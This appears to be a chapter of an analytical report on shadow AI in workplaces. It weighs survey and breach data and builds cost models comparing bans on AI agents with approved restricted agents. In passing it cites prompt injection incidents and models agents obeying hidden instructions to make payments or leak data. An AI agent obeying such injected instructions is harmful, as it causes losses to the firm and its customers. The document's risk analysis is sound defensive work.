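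Geography alone could produce a gap of this size. Breaches cost $10.22 million on average in the United States, which supplied 11 per cent of the sample, so the average elsewhere was about $3.73 million. To take invented shares, if American organisations made up 16 per cent of the high-use group and 5 per cent of the low-use group, the high-use group's breaches would cost about $700,000 more on average even if shadow AI had no effect. Differences in size, industry or the complexity of computer systems could have the same effect.

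In its list of cost factors, IBM associates shadow AI with an extra $200,321 per breach and the adoption of AI tools in general with an extra $193,511. Organisations that use a lot of AI of any kind may simply have more data and connected systems to investigate. The causation could also be reversed, since a long and expensive investigation is more likely to uncover unapproved tools.

Shadow AI may still raise costs. IBM found that breaches involving it took 247 days to identify and contain, compared with 241 for all breaches, and that 65 per cent of them exposed customers' personal data, compared with 53 per cent overall. But IBM acknowledges that its sample was not scientific, that nobody can calculate margins of error for it, and that factors it left out might explain the results. A manager therefore can't count on saving $670,000 on the next breach by removing unapproved tools.

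### The 2026 figures

The numbers are higher in the next edition, which covers 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that 43 per cent had shadow AI incidents, which cost an average of $5.39 million. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million.

If the 43 per cent is a share of all the organisations, as the 20 per cent was in 2025, breaches without a reported shadow AI incident cost about $4.69 million, or $700,000 less than those with one. The same calculation for 2025 gives a gap of about $240,000. The new gap is close to $670,000 only by coincidence, because that older figure came from comparing levels of use. Unapproved tools may have become more dangerous as more of them gained the ability to act. But IBM studies different organisations each year,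 and respondents in 2026 may have been more prepared to look for and recognise shadow AI.

IBM also asks organisations about attacks on AI they had approved, and these do include prompt injection. In the 2025 edition, 13 per cent of organisations reported a breach through their own AI models or applications, and 17 per cent of those, or about 13 of the 600 organisations, reported prompt injection. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average loss from prompt injection incidents at $5.89 million, but names no victims and does not give the number of incidents averaged.

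The 2026 data give some support to the idea that access matters for approved tools too. About 21 per cent of organisations had a breach involving an attack on their AI, and 92 per cent of those lacked proper access controls for it. In the whole sample, only 40 per cent used such controls. If "access controls" meant the same thing in both questions, about 32 per cent of organisations without them had an AI breach (0.21 × 0.92 ÷ 0.60), compared with about 4 per cent of those with them. The true difference is probably smaller, because people whose AI was breached are likely to judge that its controls were not "proper".

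## Whether restrictions reduce use or push it out of sight

Many security advisers tell managers not to respond to a loss like Community Bank's by forbidding unapproved AI tools and blocking them on the company network. *The Shadow AI Catch-22* (2026), by DNV, a risk management company that sells cyber security services, predicts that organisations that give employees simple, approved ways to use AI will have fewer incidents than those that impose strict bans.

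People who say that bans backfire may mean that some employees keep using the tool, that their employer finds it harder to see what they do with it, or that the organisation runs more total risk than it would have without the ban. Only the third would make a ban worse than no ban, and almost none of the available evidence measures total risk. Suppose 100 employees use a chatbot on their work laptops, the firm blocks it, and ten carry on using it on their phones. The remaining use is harder to see, but 90 people have stopped, so the firm is worse off only if those ten now pose more risk than all 100 did before.

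### Who recommends what

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC cited research by Microsoft when it advised organisations to reduce unapproved use rather than try to eliminate it. In that research, 71 per cent of UK employees had used AI tools their employer hadn't approved. Microsoft sells one of the main approved alternatives. The figure doesn't show what happens when an employer forbids unapproved tools.

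Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed Australian infrastructure managers, several of whom expected a ban to move use onto personal devices, where, one said, "we can't see it at all". Another pointed out that staff can always photograph their screens. Most of the organisations preferred to monitor what employees did and talk to them about it. One organisation recorded more than 1,300 alerts about sensitive data in a month.

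But visibility lowers risk only if somebody can act on it in time. An employer that watches employees upload contracts to a chatbot learns who needs training, though the contracts have already left the company. If an agent can make payments, the log entry may arrive after the money has gone. Some of the managers who wanted to keep that visibility had also found little reason to act on it. One said his organisation had not yet seen enough risk to justify drastic enforcement.

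Netskope, which sells software that monitors and filters cloud traffic, advises organisations in its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* to allow the reputable apps they already use and block all others. Its evidence comes from its customers' traffic between October 2024 and October 2025. The number of AI apps it tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600, while the number in use at the average organisation rose only from 6 to 8. Netskope concludes that block policies have generally been very effective.

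That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Most of the 1,600 apps would probably have attracted few users anyway, and an app on an employee's own phone wouldn't normally show up in a company's traffic. The apps that Netskope's customers block most often are ZeroGPT, which checks whether a text was written by AI, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Employees can easily find substitutes for either one, so blocking it probably causes much less evasion than blocking every tool that does the same job.

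A better argument for blocking comes from the one Australian organisation that reported no unapproved use, which blocked unapproved AI tools early in ChatGPT's rise. Early blocking may work because preventing a habit is easier than breaking one. But the organisation's employees may also be using AI tools on their phones without their managers knowing.

The two sides mostly disagree about whether to block unapproved AI tools before a good alternative exists or only afterwards. Hardly anybody recommends forbidding all AI or allowing all of it. Netskope's advice leaves approved apps available, and some of the Australian organisations that favoured dialogue blocked public chatbots once they had an approved one to offer.

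### Why people work around rules

*The Compliance Budget* (2008), by Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham, is an influential account of why employees follow or break security policies. It draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies, who weighed the effort a rule required against what they and the company gained from it. Beautement and his colleagues compared people's willingness to make this effort to a budget. Every password change, form and blocked website uses up some of it, and when it runs out, people start to break rules, including sensible ones.

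If employees have limited patience for workplace rules, the effect of a ban on AI agents depends partly on rules that have nothing to do with AI. A clerk who already struggles with an expense system and three separate logins has less patience left for the ban than a colleague who doesn't. A firm could then make its most important restriction easier to follow by dropping rules that protect nothing.

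Nobody can measure how much of the budget an employee has left, which weakens the theory. Whether she breaks a rule or keeps it, the theory can explain the outcome afterwards by assuming that she had run out or had some left. A firm could still test it by removing a pointless rule in some departments and checking whether people there comply better with the remaining rules.

Employees who run out of patience rarely give up on the task. The NCSC's *Shadow IT* guidance, from July 2023, lists reasons people turn to unapproved technology, including too little storage, no way to share files with a third party, and a request process that is slow or doesn't work. The New Zealand agency's *Managing unsanctioned IT* gives the example of somebody who forwards work emails to a personal account. With AI, an employee can photograph a contract and give the picture to a chatbot on a phone, so the contract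 leaves the company even though the block on the laptop works as designed.

### Blame and concealment

The NCSC's guidance tells organisations to take a no-blame approach to unapproved tools, because punishing one employee will make colleagues reluctant to mention their own. The companion post, *Spotlight on shadow IT*, repeats the point and tells organisations to provide an approved service that meets the same need, such as a supported messaging app for staff who use an unmonitored one.

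It is plausible that punishment leads people to hide their use of unapproved tools, but the guidance doesn't include an estimate of how many do so. Some workers hide their use even when nobody has threatened them. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) cites a survey from February 2023 in which 70 per cent of workers who used ChatGPT at work weren't telling their employers. ChatGPT was then less than three months old, so few of those employers can have had a rule against it. An amnesty might bring some of this use into the open, but probably not all of it.

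The NCSC guidance tells organisations to limit the creation of unapproved IT "at all times", and recommends network controls, scanners and software that finds unknown devices. It warns against "unnecessary lockdowns", such as giving staff no instant messaging at all, but it doesn't oppose restrictions in general, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. A firm that refuses to let an agent make payments and gives a good reason can still follow all of this advice.

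The NCSC recommends giving employees quick access to unusual services, under controls that the organisation can tighten later. This works for a file-sharing site, where the first week's use is unlikely to be disastrous, but it fits agents badly. The six agencies recommend starting agents under tight controls and loosening them later, since an agent with permission to make payments can do irreversible harm on its first day. A firm could combine the two approaches by approving a restricted agent within days and taking much longer over any high-impact permission.

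### Danish workers under different employer policies

The best evidence on employers comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, with help from the national statistics office. The workers came from 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accountants, software developers, lawyers and office clerks. Humlum and Vestergaard compared people of similar age, gender and experience in the same occupation whose employers had taken different approaches to chatbots.

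| What the employer did | Workers who had ever used an AI chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

The 41 per cent figure shows that many people start using chatbots without any help from their employer, but it doesn't show how many defy a ban. An employer that did none of these things may have allowed chatbots, forbidden them or never mentioned them. Only about 6 per cent of workers said their employer prohibited chatbots. Another 13 per cent said it had no policy, and 18 per cent didn't know what the policy was. A ban couldn't have deterred workers who didn't know about it or led them to hide their use.

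In the same survey, the share of workers who had ever used a chatbot at work was roughly a third of the usual rate where the employer prohibited them. The average across the whole survey was about 60 per cent, which suggests that around one in five workers under a ban had used one. Some of them may have stopped when the ban came in, since the question covered any past use.

This supports the claim that some use persists, but it also suggests that bans reduce use considerably. If use falls to a third, the remaining use would have to be more than three times as dangerous as before for a ban to raise total risk. People may not admit to breaking a rule, even to a statistics office, but if only half admitted it, the true figure would be about 40 per cent, still well below 60.

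The comparison can't prove that bans caused the difference. Employers weren't assigned policies at random, and Humlum and Vestergaard call their analysis of employer initiatives descriptive. A firm may ban chatbots because its work is sensitive, and its employees may be cautious for the same reason. Workers also reported the policy themselves, and those who use a chatbot every day may be more likely to think it's allowed. Humlum and Vestergaard's results for encouragement held up when they used colleagues' reports of the policy instead, so this reporting problem is less of a concern for encouragement than for bans.

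Economists disagree about how much employers drive the use of AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites a study in which employers' encouragement was the main predictor of differences between countries, but its own analysis of European workers points more to employees' skills, the kind of tasks they do and how much say they have at work. If employers drive adoption, a firm may avoid much of the use by not promoting it, but if employees do, a ban has to overcome existing demand. The Danish figures suggest that both matter, since 41 per cent had used a chatbot without any initiative from their employer, and far more had used one when there was an initiative.

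### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's sudden loss of ChatGPT in 2023 provides a natural experiment, because neighbouring countries kept access. The Italian data protection authority blocked the service on 1 April over privacy concerns, and Italians got it back about four weeks later.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, examined the hourly output of more than 8,000 GitHub programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block began, then recovered. To find out whether people were getting round the block, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated from other countries' figures what would have happened in Italy without it. Searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose above that estimate. More people than estimated also connected to Tor,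 a network that disguises where traffic comes from, through unlisted entry points called bridges. The number using its public entry points rose only slightly.

Some Italians therefore almost certainly evaded the ban within days, but it's much harder to say how many. People who searched didn't necessarily install anything, and the search figures cover everyone online, including people who had no use for ChatGPT at work. We can't infer the number from the recovery in programmers' output either. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot remained available throughout, so programmers could have switched to a legal tool.

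Researchers also disagree about how much the ban reduced productivity. *Beyond Code* (2025) puts the immediate fall among Italian developers at 8.7 per cent, far less than Kreitmeir and Raschky's estimate of half. It also explains that evasion makes such estimates too low, because programmers who evade the ban lose little but still count as part of the affected group. If a third of programmers evaded the ban and lost nothing, an average fall of 8.7 per cent would mean that the others lost about 13 per cent. If two-thirds did, the others would have lost about 26 per cent. The output figures alone don't show which case is correct.

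An employer's ban is harder to evade than Italy's in some ways and easier in others. The Italian order was aimed at OpenAI, so a programmer who used a VPN risked nothing, whereas an employee who does so at work may lose her job. The firm may also prevent her from installing a VPN on its laptop. But the Italian block also covered phones. If a firm blocks ChatGPT on its own network, an employee can often use her phone instead, which takes no technical skill and leaves no trace in the firm's logs. The Italian case shows how quickly people react when they lose a useful tool, but it's a poor guide to how many employees would break their employer's rule.

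### Personal accounts after approved tools arrive

As employers introduced approved AI accounts, Netskope measured the share of AI users who signed in with personal accounts, accounts their organisation managed, or both.

| Share of AI users at Netskope's customers | A year earlier | By October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used a personal account | 78% | 47% |
| Used an account the organisation managed | 25% | 62% |
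| Used both | 4% | 9% |

Approved tools may have reduced the share of AI users with personal accounts from 78 to 47 per cent, but the number of these users rose because the number of people using AI at the average organisation tripled over the same period. An organisation that started with 100 AI users would have 78 using personal accounts. A year later it would have 300 AI users, and the number using personal accounts would have risen by about 80 per cent, to 141.

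Approved accounts may still have helped. If the share had stayed at 78 per cent, 234 of the 300 people would have been using personal accounts. However, some of the 300 probably started using AI only because their employer gave them an account, so the number without approved accounts would have been lower than 234. Measuring the real effect would require comparing organisations that introduced approved accounts with similar ones that hadn't yet.

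More sensitive data also left these organisations. Incidents in which users broke a data policy doubled, to an average of 223 a month. They grew more slowly than the number of users, which tripled, or the number of prompts, which grew sixfold. But half of the organisations had no enforceable data policy for AI apps, and Netskope believes the incident count is too low.

Personal accounts were still common in 2026, when *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* reported that nearly half of workplace AI conversations used them (Gomez, 2026). Gomez's employer, Akamai, also sells AI security products. Her figure counts conversations and Netskope's counts people, so comparing them doesn't show whether the share changed. Some employers permit personal accounts, and neither figure separates permitted from forbidden use.

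Interviews and anecdotes suggest why employees stay with unapproved tools after they get an approved one. Staff at several Australian organisations kept using unapproved tools after their employer introduced an approved assistant, usually Microsoft Copilot, especially where they thought it lacked functions or was hard to get. Compare the Cloud's *What UK IT Managers Are Actually Doing About Shadow AI* draws on 226 replies to a question that an IT manager posted online in July 2026. It concludes that when organisations block a tool and then supply a safe alternative, employees frequently reject the alternative and go back to unapproved tools. IT managers with this problem are more likely to answer such a question than those without it, so the replies can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

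### What employees say they would do

In a 2024 survey of 6,000 office workers by the software company Software AG, 46 per cent said they would keep using personal AI tools even if their employer banned them. Taken at face value, this means a ban would stop up to half of the use, though advocates of permissive policies often cite the figure as proof that bans fail.

The survey answers may not match what employees would do, because respondents risk nothing by saying they would defy their employer, and the question doesn't specify a punishment or offer an approved alternative. Some who say they would carry on would stop after the first warning, while some who say they would obey would start again at the next deadline. The Danish workers at least reported what they had done under a real policy, and their answers suggest less defiance.

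Hypothetical questions are more useful for finding out who might break a rule. Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) asked Norwegian students about invented situations in which ChatGPT was allowed or forbidden. Men were more likely than women to say they would use it despite a ban, which accounted for much of the gender gap in use. A ban may therefore leave the tool mainly to people who care less about rules, and they may also be careless with data. The experiment didn't test that, and students face different penalties from employees.

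### Samsung and JPMorgan

Samsung is the best-known company to have banned ChatGPT. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* describes an initial ban, usually left out of the story, which the company later lifted. Three engineers in its semiconductor division then leaked sensitive material by entering it into ChatGPT. One pasted in source code from a database, one asked it to diagnose code for finding defects in equipment, and one had it write the minutes of an internal meeting. Samsung banned generative AI tools again, and in November 2023 it announced its own language model, Gauss.

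The engineers leaked this material when ChatGPT was allowed, and advice to be careful evidently didn't stop three specialists. The incident is therefore evidence that permission without technical controls is risky, not that bans push use out of sight. It may also show the value of visibility, since Samsung found out about these leaks and might never have done so if the engineers had used their phones during the first ban.

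JPMorgan Chase also moved from blocking outside tools to supplying its own. The bank restricted employees' use of ChatGPT in February 2023. By August 2024, CNBC reported, more than 60,000 employees could use LLM Suite, an assistant that gave them access to OpenAI's models through the bank's own system. Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, launched a similar tool called DanskeGPT in March 2024.

JPMorgan's employees spent more than a year under a restriction before most of them had an approved alternative. That period would be a good test of whether a restriction pushes use out of sight if anyone had counted how many employees used ChatGPT on their phones before, during and after it. Neither JPMorgan nor Samsung has published such a count. Both companies evidently decided that a ban wasn't enough in the long run, but the reason may have been productivity rather than employees evading the rule.

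### Whether a restricted agent meets the demand

All of this evidence concerns chatbots. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of firms that ban agents with firms that offer restricted ones. Kakao, Naver and Meta banned OpenClaw in early 2026, but none of them has said how many employees were using it or how many stopped.

Approving an agent without high-impact permissions should push less use out of sight than a ban would, because employees would still have a useful tool. How much less depends on what employees want an agent for. The drafting, research and coding help that the Australian managers described doesn't require permission to move money or delete data. Some of their organisations had already switched off the agent functions in an AI product and left the rest available, which is close to what the security agencies recommend.

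The clerk who was tired of waiting for payment approvals is a different case, because the restriction is meant to block what she wants. If other employees are like her, the people who only wanted help with drafting will switch to an approved agent first, and those still using unapproved agents will be the ones who want them to do dangerous things.

Suppose 50 employees use unapproved agents, 45 to draft emails and 5 to make payments. If the expected loss is 1 for each drafting agent and 20 for each paying agent, the total is 145. If all 45 drafters switch to the approved agent, the number of unapproved users falls by 90 per cent, but the expected loss from unapproved agents falls by only 31 per cent, to 100. A security team that counts only users would therefore overestimate how much the risk had fallen.

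The real benefit could be larger, because unapproved agents often have more permissions than their users need. A browser agent used only to draft emails can still reach any payments website where its user is signed in, and moving that user to an approved agent removes this risk too. A firm should therefore track both how many people use unapproved agents and what permissions those agents have.

The firm may also be able to meet the clerk's need without giving any agent permission to pay. She wants payments to go out on time, and a second approver at month-end, or a promise to answer within an hour, might satisfy her as well as an agent would. The NCSC's advice to find the need behind an unapproved tool is most useful in cases like this, where the need is for a faster process.

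Providing an agent may not be enough to get employees to use it. In Denmark, 57 per cent of workers had used a chatbot where the employer provided one and did nothing else, compared with 76 per cent where it only encouraged use. Users also reported smaller benefits where the employer supplied a chatbot or training without encouragement. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that such employers may have been trying to prevent misuse more than to raise productivity. A firm that licenses a restricted agent without encouraging its use, and then lists what it mustn't do, could end up with a tool that few people want. But encouragement also adds risk, because it increases total use and even the approved agent carries some risk.

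A large firm could measure most of this itself. It could give a restricted agent to half of its departments, chosen at random, and to the rest three months later. During those three months, it would count new OAuth grants to outside AI services and unknown agents on work laptops, and record what each one could do. It would need an anonymous survey to cover personal phones, which those counts miss. If the departments with the approved agent had fewer unapproved agents than the others, but just as many with access to payments, the firm would know that it had met the demand for drafting but had not reduced the dangerous use.

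## When a restriction lowers total exposure

Some employees will use unapproved agents whether a firm bans agents or supplies a restricted one. To choose between the two policies, a manager has to compare the firm's exposure under each, which is the total loss it can expect per year from approved and unapproved agents combined.

### The calculation

Suppose a firm with N employees bans agents. A share s_b of the employees use unapproved agents anyway, and each of these users brings an expected loss of H_u a year. The firm's exposure is

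N × s_b × H_u

Now suppose the firm provides an approved agent without high-impact permissions. A share p of employees use it, with an expected loss of H_a each, and a share s_a still use unapproved agents. Exposure is then

N × (p × H_a + s_a × H_u)

Anyone who uses both kinds counts in both shares. Comparing the two expressions, the ban is safer only if

s_b − s_a < p × H_a / H_u

The left side is how much the approved agent reduces unapproved use. The right side is the share of employees who, using unapproved agents, would together cause the same loss as the approved agents. N cancels out, so the size of the firm makes no difference.

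The numbers in this example are invented. The firm has 1,000 employees. An unapproved agent causes an average loss of £1,000 a year, and an approved restricted agent causes an average loss of £100. The last row adds a third policy, which is to approve an agent with high-impact permissions that causes an average loss of £600.

| Policy | Loss from approved agents | Loss from unapproved agents | Exposure |
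|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, 30% use agents anyway | None | 300 × £1,000 | £300,000 |
| Ban, 12% use agents anyway | None | 120 × £1,000 | £120,000 |
| Approved restricted agent, 80% use it | 800 × £100 | 100 × £1,000 | £180,000 |
| Approved agent with high-impact permissions, 85% use it | 850 × £600 | 50 × £1,000 | £560,000 |

The 800 restricted agents lose the same amount as 80 unapproved ones, so providing them lowers exposure only if they replace more than 80. If 30 per cent of employees would defy a ban, the restricted agents replace 200 unapproved ones and exposure is £120,000 lower than under the ban. If only 12 per cent would, they replace 20 and exposure is £60,000 higher. The two policies are equal when 18 per cent would defy the ban. In the Danish survey, about one in five workers under a ban had used a chatbot at work. Even if that figure applied to agents, it would be too close to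 18 per cent to show which policy is safer.

Granting high-impact permissions moves another 50 employees off unapproved agents, which saves £50,000, but it adds £430,000 to the losses from approved agents. In this example, displacement is therefore a reason to offer a usable restricted agent but a very weak reason to drop the restriction. To justify letting the agent make payments because staff will otherwise go around the rule, a manager would have to expect 48 per cent of the workforce to run unapproved agents alongside the restricted one.

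### Which inputs reverse the result

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were. Thirty per cent of employees defy the ban unless the row changes that share.

| Input | Value in the example | The ban becomes safer if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Share who defy a ban | 30% | Below 18% |
| Share who use unapproved agents despite having an approved one | 10% | Above 22% |
| Loss per unapproved agent | £1,000 | Below £400 |
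| Loss per restricted agent | £100 | Above £250 |
| Share who use the restricted agent | 80% | No value is high enough |

A firm can influence the loss per restricted agent more directly than the others. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written by two US Federal Reserve economists in a personal capacity, breaks this loss down by adapting the formula banks use for bad loans. Expected harm is the probability of a harmful action multiplied by its severity and by its "blast radius", meaning how far the harm spreads. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of obeying a hidden instruction, which would cost £3,000 on each of the ten accounts it can reach. Its expected annual loss is £600. If withholding permission to make payments cuts the cost to £500 an account, the expected loss falls to £100, even though the agent is still as likely to obey the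 instruction.

An agent can be restricted in name and still lose the firm more than £250 a year, for example if it can't make payments but can leak contracts by email. The firm would then be running 800 agents that it wrongly believed were safe.

Some evidence links narrower permissions to fewer incidents. In a survey of 205 security and infrastructure leaders that Teleport (2026) commissioned, 76 per cent of organisations with over-privileged AI reported an incident, compared with 17 per cent of those that gave AI only the access a task needs. The ratio is about 4.5, whereas the example assumes that high-impact permissions multiply the loss by six. Replacing six with 4.5 would put exposure under the third policy at £432,500, still more than twice that of the restricted agent.

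Teleport sells access-control software, and its survey counts organisations with incidents, not losses per user. People whose AI has just caused an incident are also more likely to decide that it had too much access. But withholding a payment permission mainly reduces the severity of incidents, which a count leaves out, so the true ratio of losses could be higher than 4.5.

The loss per unapproved agent is even harder to estimate. An expected loss of £1,000 could mean a £4 million breach with a yearly chance of 1 in 4,000 for each user. A firm with 300 such users would have a breach about every thirteen years, so after ten years without one it could hardly tell whether the expected loss was £1,000 or £300. The restricted agent has lower exposure than the ban if the loss is £1,000, but higher exposure if it is £300. IBM's breach reports can't supply the figure, since they cover only organisations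 that had a breach. More than two-thirds of those organisations also had no governance process to limit unapproved AI (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026), so their losses may not resemble those of a firm with a ban.

### When the remaining users are the riskiest

The formula assumes that an unapproved agent is equally dangerous under either policy. But the policy affects who keeps using unapproved agents, and those people may differ from the average user.

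AI use at work is very uneven. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a security company that Akamai bought. The average user had 36 conversations with AI tools, half of users had 12 or fewer, and the top 5 per cent had at least 144. That top group accounted for at least a fifth of all conversations. If a ban stopped everyone outside that group, the number of users would fall by 95 per cent, but conversations would fall by at most 80 per cent. The number of conversations is only a rough guide to risk, because one agent with access to payments can do more damage than many chats about wording.

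People who keep using unapproved agents after the firm approves a restricted one are also likely to be those who want what it can't do. This can reverse the result in the worked example without changing either share of users. Suppose that of the 300 people who would defy a ban, 200 only want help with drafting and lose the firm £250 each, while 100 want an agent that can make payments and lose it £2,500 each. Exposure under the ban is still £300,000. If the firm provides a restricted agent and the 200 drafters switch to it, the other 100 still lose the firm £250,000, and the approved agents add £80,000. The total is £330,000, so exposure is now lower under the ban.

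The approved agent replaced 200 unapproved ones, just as before, but they were the wrong 200.

### New users and false confidence

At least 500 of the 800 people using the approved agent would not have used any agent under the ban. The firm takes on at least £50,000 of exposure from their use only because it supplied the tool.

Public health researchers have long worked with the same trade-off. National Academies Press' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter in a tobacco report, uses a formula by MacCoun and Reuter in which total harm equals the harm per use, times the number of uses per user, times the number of users. A safer product lowers the harm per use, but it can increase the number of users and how often they use it if people think it's safe enough to start or to use more.

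Cars are the best-studied case. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman found that drivers took enough extra risks in safer cars to cancel out the benefit. Later research mostly found that people drove faster but deaths still fell. One study found that air bags reduced deaths by between 14 and 26 per cent. It also found that deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose, so some of the danger moved to people outside the car. A firm could similarly miss harm that moves to others if it counted only its own losses and not those of customers whose data its agents handle.

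If employees trusted the approved agent enough to give it twice as many outside emails, its expected loss might double to £200, and exposure would rise to £260,000, still below the ban's £300,000. If they gave it three times as many, exposure would be £340,000 and the ban would be safer. According to the chapter, theory alone usually can't determine which policy reduces total harm, and a policy aimed purely at abstinence is sometimes best.

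### Counting the work that agents save

Exposure does not include the benefits of agents. When only 12 per cent of employees defy the ban, the ban has £60,000 less exposure than the approved restricted agent, or £75 for each of the 800 people who would use that agent. If the agent saves each of them more than £75 of work a year after licence fees, which is three hours at £25 an hour, the firm is better off providing it. This comparison excludes the work saved by unapproved agents, which is similar under the two policies because nearly the same number of people use them.

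The same reasoning could justify high-impact permissions, but the agent would have to save much more work. These permissions add £380,000 of exposure compared with the restricted agent. If the restricted agent saves £300 of work per user, or £240,000 in total, the more powerful one has to save £620,000. That is about £730 for each of its 850 users, more than twice the restricted agent's saving per user.

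Many organisations evidently find restricted agents worth running. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval. Irreversible actions were rare in the same data, but their frequency is a poor measure of their value. An agent in an accounts department may make twenty tool calls to read and match an invoice and only one to pay it, yet the payment is what the clerk is waiting for.

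Average savings can also hide differences between workers. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a field study of 5,172 customer support workers in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 per cent on average. Most of the gain went to less experienced workers, and the most experienced sometimes did worse work. The review concludes that agentic AI has no stable, generally positive effect.

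This is a reason to decide permissions job by job. Suppose 50 employees would each save £5,000 a year if their agent had a high-impact permission, and nobody else would save anything. Granting it to only those 50 saves £250,000 and adds £25,000 of exposure, while granting it to everyone saves the same amount and adds £380,000 of exposure.

### Rare and very large losses

Among firms with an expected loss of £1,000 a year, most would lose nothing for years and a few would lose millions. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) describes this pattern in a large database of cyber incidents. About 85 per cent of them cost less than $2 million, and 0.17 per cent cost more than $1 billion. The smaller incidents therefore contribute at most $1.7 million (0.85 × $2 million) to the average loss per incident, while the billion-dollar ones contribute at least $1.7 million (0.0017 × $1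 billion). A firm that estimated its expected loss from the smaller incidents alone would miss at least half of the combined contribution of these two groups.

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, compared insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 with 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years. They found that an event ten times larger is only five to seven times rarer. Losses between $10 million and $100 million would therefore contribute 1.4 to 2 times as much to the average loss as those between $1 million and $10 million, and the next band up would contribute still more. Without a cap on the size of losses, the average would be infinite.

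Researchers disagree about whether cyber losses are that extreme. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) lists earlier studies whose estimates also imply an infinite average, but *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) found a finite one in complaints to the French gendarmerie. A single firm's average loss has to be finite because the firm can't lose more than it owns, but that average may still depend mostly on how bad the worst case is. None of these datasets isolates losses from AI agents.

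Suppose that every agent with high-impact permissions, approved or not, also has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of causing a £20 million loss. This adds £1,000 to its expected annual loss. Suppose too that all the unapproved agents have these permissions and that the restricted agents can't cause a loss of this kind.

| Policy | Exposure before | Exposure with the rare loss | Yearly chance of a £20 million loss |
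|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, 30% use agents anyway | £300,000 | £600,000 | 1.5% |
| Ban, 12% use agents anyway | £120,000 | £240,000 | 0.6% |
| Approved restricted agent | £180,000 | £280,000 | 0.5% |
| Approved agent with high-impact permissions | £560,000 | £1,460,000 | 4.4% |

When the rare loss is counted, the restricted agent compares better with both alternatives. It now has lower exposure than the ban if more than 14 per cent of employees would defy the ban, down from 18 per cent. At 12 per cent defiance, the ban still has lower exposure, but it no longer has the lower chance of a disaster.

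These probabilities assume each agent fails independently. Approved agents usually share a model and a configuration, so a hidden instruction that works on one may work on all of them. Suppose each of the 800 restricted agents has a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing £10,000. If they fail independently, the firm has about eight losses a year, for a fairly predictable total of £80,000. If they all fail together, it loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £8 million in the remaining year. The expected loss is £80,000 a year either way, but a firm that could not survive losing £8 million might reasonably prefer a ban even if it meant higher exposure.

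Nagaraj and Lee prove a version of this for large groups of agents. Adding agents that share a model doesn't dilute their common risk the way adding borrowers dilutes the risk of a single bad loan. They also conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm, so monitoring can't replace it. This conclusion assumes that nobody can review the harmful action in time. A person who has to release each payment, for example, does review it in time, so the conclusion doesn't rule out human approval. The numbers in their paper are illustrative, and they leave estimating the real ones to others.

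A ban reduces the number of agents that one flaw can affect, but it doesn't remove the shared risk, because unapproved agents often run on the same few models.

Insurance may not cover the worst case, in which one cause produces losses for many customers at once. Insurers call this accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) judges that this risk from AI is currently low, or manageable if policies exclude it, but expects it to grow quickly as more firms depend on a few model providers. Excluding it leaves the loss with the firm. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) quotes an insurance broker's warning that insurers can absorb a large loss from one customer but can't easily price a failure at an AI provider that hits many customers at once.

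### A model that assumes bans do nothing

The break-even condition depends on how many people defy a ban. In *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, Bello and Hastings (2026) studied employees who use personal AI accounts for work. They reviewed 24 studies and six framework documents, built a scoring model, and reported that prohibition leaves risk close to its baseline, which seems to show that a ban barely helps. Canale and Soulis already cite this as a finding to support their statement that "Prohibition alone does not solve the problem".

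The model ranks organisations on five levels of maturity and gives each level some of seven families of technical control. These include tools that block websites, stop sensitive data from leaving, and limit who can reach it. The coverage score is the share of the families in use:

coverage = active control families / 7

The second measure is the framework gap index. Published frameworks for managing AI risk assume that the organisation owns the AI, and Bello and Hastings assume that only a quarter of the frameworks' coverage can be enforced when the employee owns the account. This produces a starting gap of about 0.77, meaning that 77 per cent of what the frameworks should cover is missing or unenforceable. Technical controls then shrink the gap:

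gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × coverage)

| Level | Control families in use | Coverage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 2. Awareness | 1 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 3. Guardrails | 3 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 4. Integrated | 6 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| 5. Optimized | 7 | 1 | 0.08 |

Bello and Hastings's model gives prohibition no technical controls, so its coverage is zero and its gap is 0.77 × 1. This equals the baseline gap because they define the baseline as the gap at Level 1, which is prohibition. The model has no organisation without a rule for comparison. Their result therefore follows from the definitions and would be the same if every employee obeyed the ban.

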